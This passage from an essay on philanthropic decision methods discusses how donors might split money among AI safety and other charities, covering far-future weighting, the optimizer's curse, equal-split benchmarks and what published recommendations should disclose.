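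In the earlier example, Sentinel Bio scores about 10^31 and GiveWell about 20,000 when Rethink Priorities gives benefits after 500 years a weight of 0.10. Nearly all of Sentinel Bio's score comes from the far future, so the donor would have to lower that weight to about 2 × 10^−28 to bring the score down to GiveWell's level. Nobody can have a considered opinion about whether a weight should be above or below that number, so in practice the donor chooses between giving the far future zero weight and letting it decide the result.

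Two features of the model soften the result. Worldviews that exclude the far future still determine part of the decision, and very risk-averse worldviews may favour avoiding a fund that could accidentally raise existential risk, because a permanent harm would be enormous too.

By contrast, the size of the reduction for work outside AI safety barely changed the results, though it sounds decisive for AI. Marcus, one of the staff, set the reduction at 40 per cent after informally asking several people and using his own judgement. Raising it to 90 per cent gave AI work little more money, since people whose worldview makes them avoid long shots will still avoid them when the alternatives get worse. A donor could have spent months improving the estimate with almost no effect on the allocation.

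Rethink Priorities promised in May to publish a more detailed sensitivity analysis soon. In mid-November, its methodology page still described the analysis as work in progress. Until it appears, donors can test individual inputs with the public tool, but can't see how much the recommended split shifts when many inputs change together.

The value placed on the far future matters less when choosing between AI safety organisations. If A, B and C all reduce the same risk of extinction, changing that value multiplies all three scores by the same factor and leaves the split unchanged. It can change the split if one candidate mainly prevents near-term harms, such as fraud committed with today's models.

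### The optimizer's curse

All these tests treat the scores as estimates that could be too high or too low. But as Karnofsky pointed out, the highest of several rough estimates is probably too high, even if each one is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and showed that the chosen option can turn out much worse than estimated.

Their illustration has three options, each estimated with a typical error of 1. The next table shows what happens as the true values move further apart. Its figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, because a simulation error made the disappointment in the original paper too small. At a gap of 1, for example, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

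| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment with the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options are equally good, the disappointment is greatest but the choice doesn't matter. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, similarly says of decisions in general that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the result, and the decision itself may be fine. In the $1 million example, B can still be the right place for the largest grant even though the donor should expect less from it than its score implies.

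The decision itself goes wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities of the same average quality, whose true values typically varied by 100 lives per million dollars. The typical error was 50 lives per million dollars for half of the estimates and 200 for the other half. The charity with the highest estimate came from the rougher half 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the rougher half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the charity with the highest estimate overall.

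Pulling each estimate towards a prior, by the method described earlier, reversed this. The top charity in the adjusted ranking had a reliable estimate 90 per cent of the time and was the right choice about 75 per cent of the time. The adjustment worked because titotal had invented the world and so knew the true spread of values and errors. Real evaluators have to guess both, and a bad guess adds another error. A reader discussing *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* suggested that the problem could be serious for AI safety, because its value is much less certain than that of giving cash to poor people.

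That comparison is between causes. Within AI safety, all the estimates are rough, and many share the same errors. If the donor overestimates the total risk from AI, she overrates A, B and C together, so their order doesn't change. titotal notes that shared errors reduce the curse, so a correction that ignores them is too large.

A donor can also reduce the curse by using different evidence to choose an organisation and to judge how good it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares statistical methods for estimating the value of a selected option. It finds that cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value, performs best when the options are similar. Donors don't have large datasets to split, but they can ask a second person to score the leading organisation without seeing the first score. If the second score is much lower, the first was probably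 too high by chance.

### Equal splits as a benchmark

If scores are this unreliable, a donor might do just as well by dividing the money equally. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested this idea with shares. It compared an equal split with 14 methods for calculating the best portfolio, using seven datasets and judging each method on data it hadn't used. None of the 14 consistently beat the equal split on measures such as return for the risk taken, because errors in the estimates they relied on outweighed the gains from the calculations.

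Using inputs based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues found that the standard method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split of 25 assets, and 500 years for 50 assets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that an equal split is still hard to beat.

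Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind this finding supports simple rules less clearly than popular accounts suggest. Another objection, from an article in the trade magazine Benefits Canada, is that equal splits ignore information investors have.

In the $1 million example, an equal split does well. It loses 5 per cent if the weights without leverage are right and 2 per cent if Levin's are, which is less than the donor would lose by wrongly ignoring leverage. She can also estimate how accurate her scores must be for a calculated split to beat an equal one. If Levin's weights are right but each score has an independent typical error of more than about 23 per cent, the calculated split does worse on average. Without leverage, the threshold is roughly 40 per cent, because the true scores are further apart. Her estimates of counterfactual shares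 alone could easily be wrong by more than 40 per cent.

But charities differ from shares in ways that weaken the comparison. Market prices already reflect what investors know, so shares in an obviously bad company are cheap and may still be a reasonable purchase. Donors get no such discount on a bad charity. If one of three organisations achieves nothing and the other two are equally good, splitting the money equally among all three achieves 18 per cent less on the square-root curve than splitting it equally between the two good ones. The portfolio methods also required estimates of how every pair of assets moves together, which a donor who maximises expected value doesn't need.

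The result of an equal split also depends on how the organisations are listed. If A were two testing groups, each with half of A's budget, an equal split would give testing half of the money instead of a third. An equal split also won't work if it gives an organisation less than the minimum useful grant. The method is therefore most useful after a donor has made most of her judgements, by removing the organisations she thinks are weak or too small to use the money.

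She doesn't have to choose between the two methods. She can also average the calculated shares with equal ones:

```
A    (25.4 + 33.3) / 2   =   29.4%
B    (50.8 + 33.3) / 2   =   42.1%
C    (23.7 + 33.3) / 2   =   28.5%
```

This is close to the split that limits the worst case, and it loses less than 1 per cent if Levin's weights are right.

### What a published recommendation should disclose

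Anyone who publishes a split should list every input with its date and source, and mark which ones are guesses, so that readers can recalculate the split and find mistakes. After the Cross-Cause Fund's first distribution, a reader asked about the estimated number of hens that a campaign helps per dollar. While checking the answer, a Rethink Priorities staff member found that the top of the published range should have been 29 instead of 22.

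The same exchange also showed that the best estimates available to Rethink Priorities measured the average effect of past spending, although the fund is meant to direct money by the effect of the next dollar. To allow for the difference, staff had cut one of the two hen estimates by 70 per cent, which they called a rough guess. Publishers should state whether a recommendation's payoffs are average or marginal, and how they converted one into the other, because a 70 per cent cut changes a split far more than most discount rates do.

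Choices of method need testing as much as numbers do. Rethink Priorities says that its threshold for distrusting the top 2.5 per cent of outcomes is a judgement call, and that another threshold would have given different results. It also keeps a public log of changes and errors, and discloses that it has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, whose funds its model evaluates.

Readers also need to know how many organisations the publisher considered and why it excluded the others. The best of 50 rough scores is probably more inflated than the best of three, and a reader who sees only the winners can't allow for that.

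The publisher should print the break-even values and the loss from being wrong next to the recommended split. In the worked example, readers would see that B gets the largest grant unless more than 33 per cent of decision importance falls before 2029 or B's counterfactual share is below 0.57, and that A and C are too close to rank. A reader who puts 40 per cent before 2029 would then know that the recommendation doesn't fit her view. The publisher can also use these limits to decide when to recalculate, which in this field may be only a few months later.
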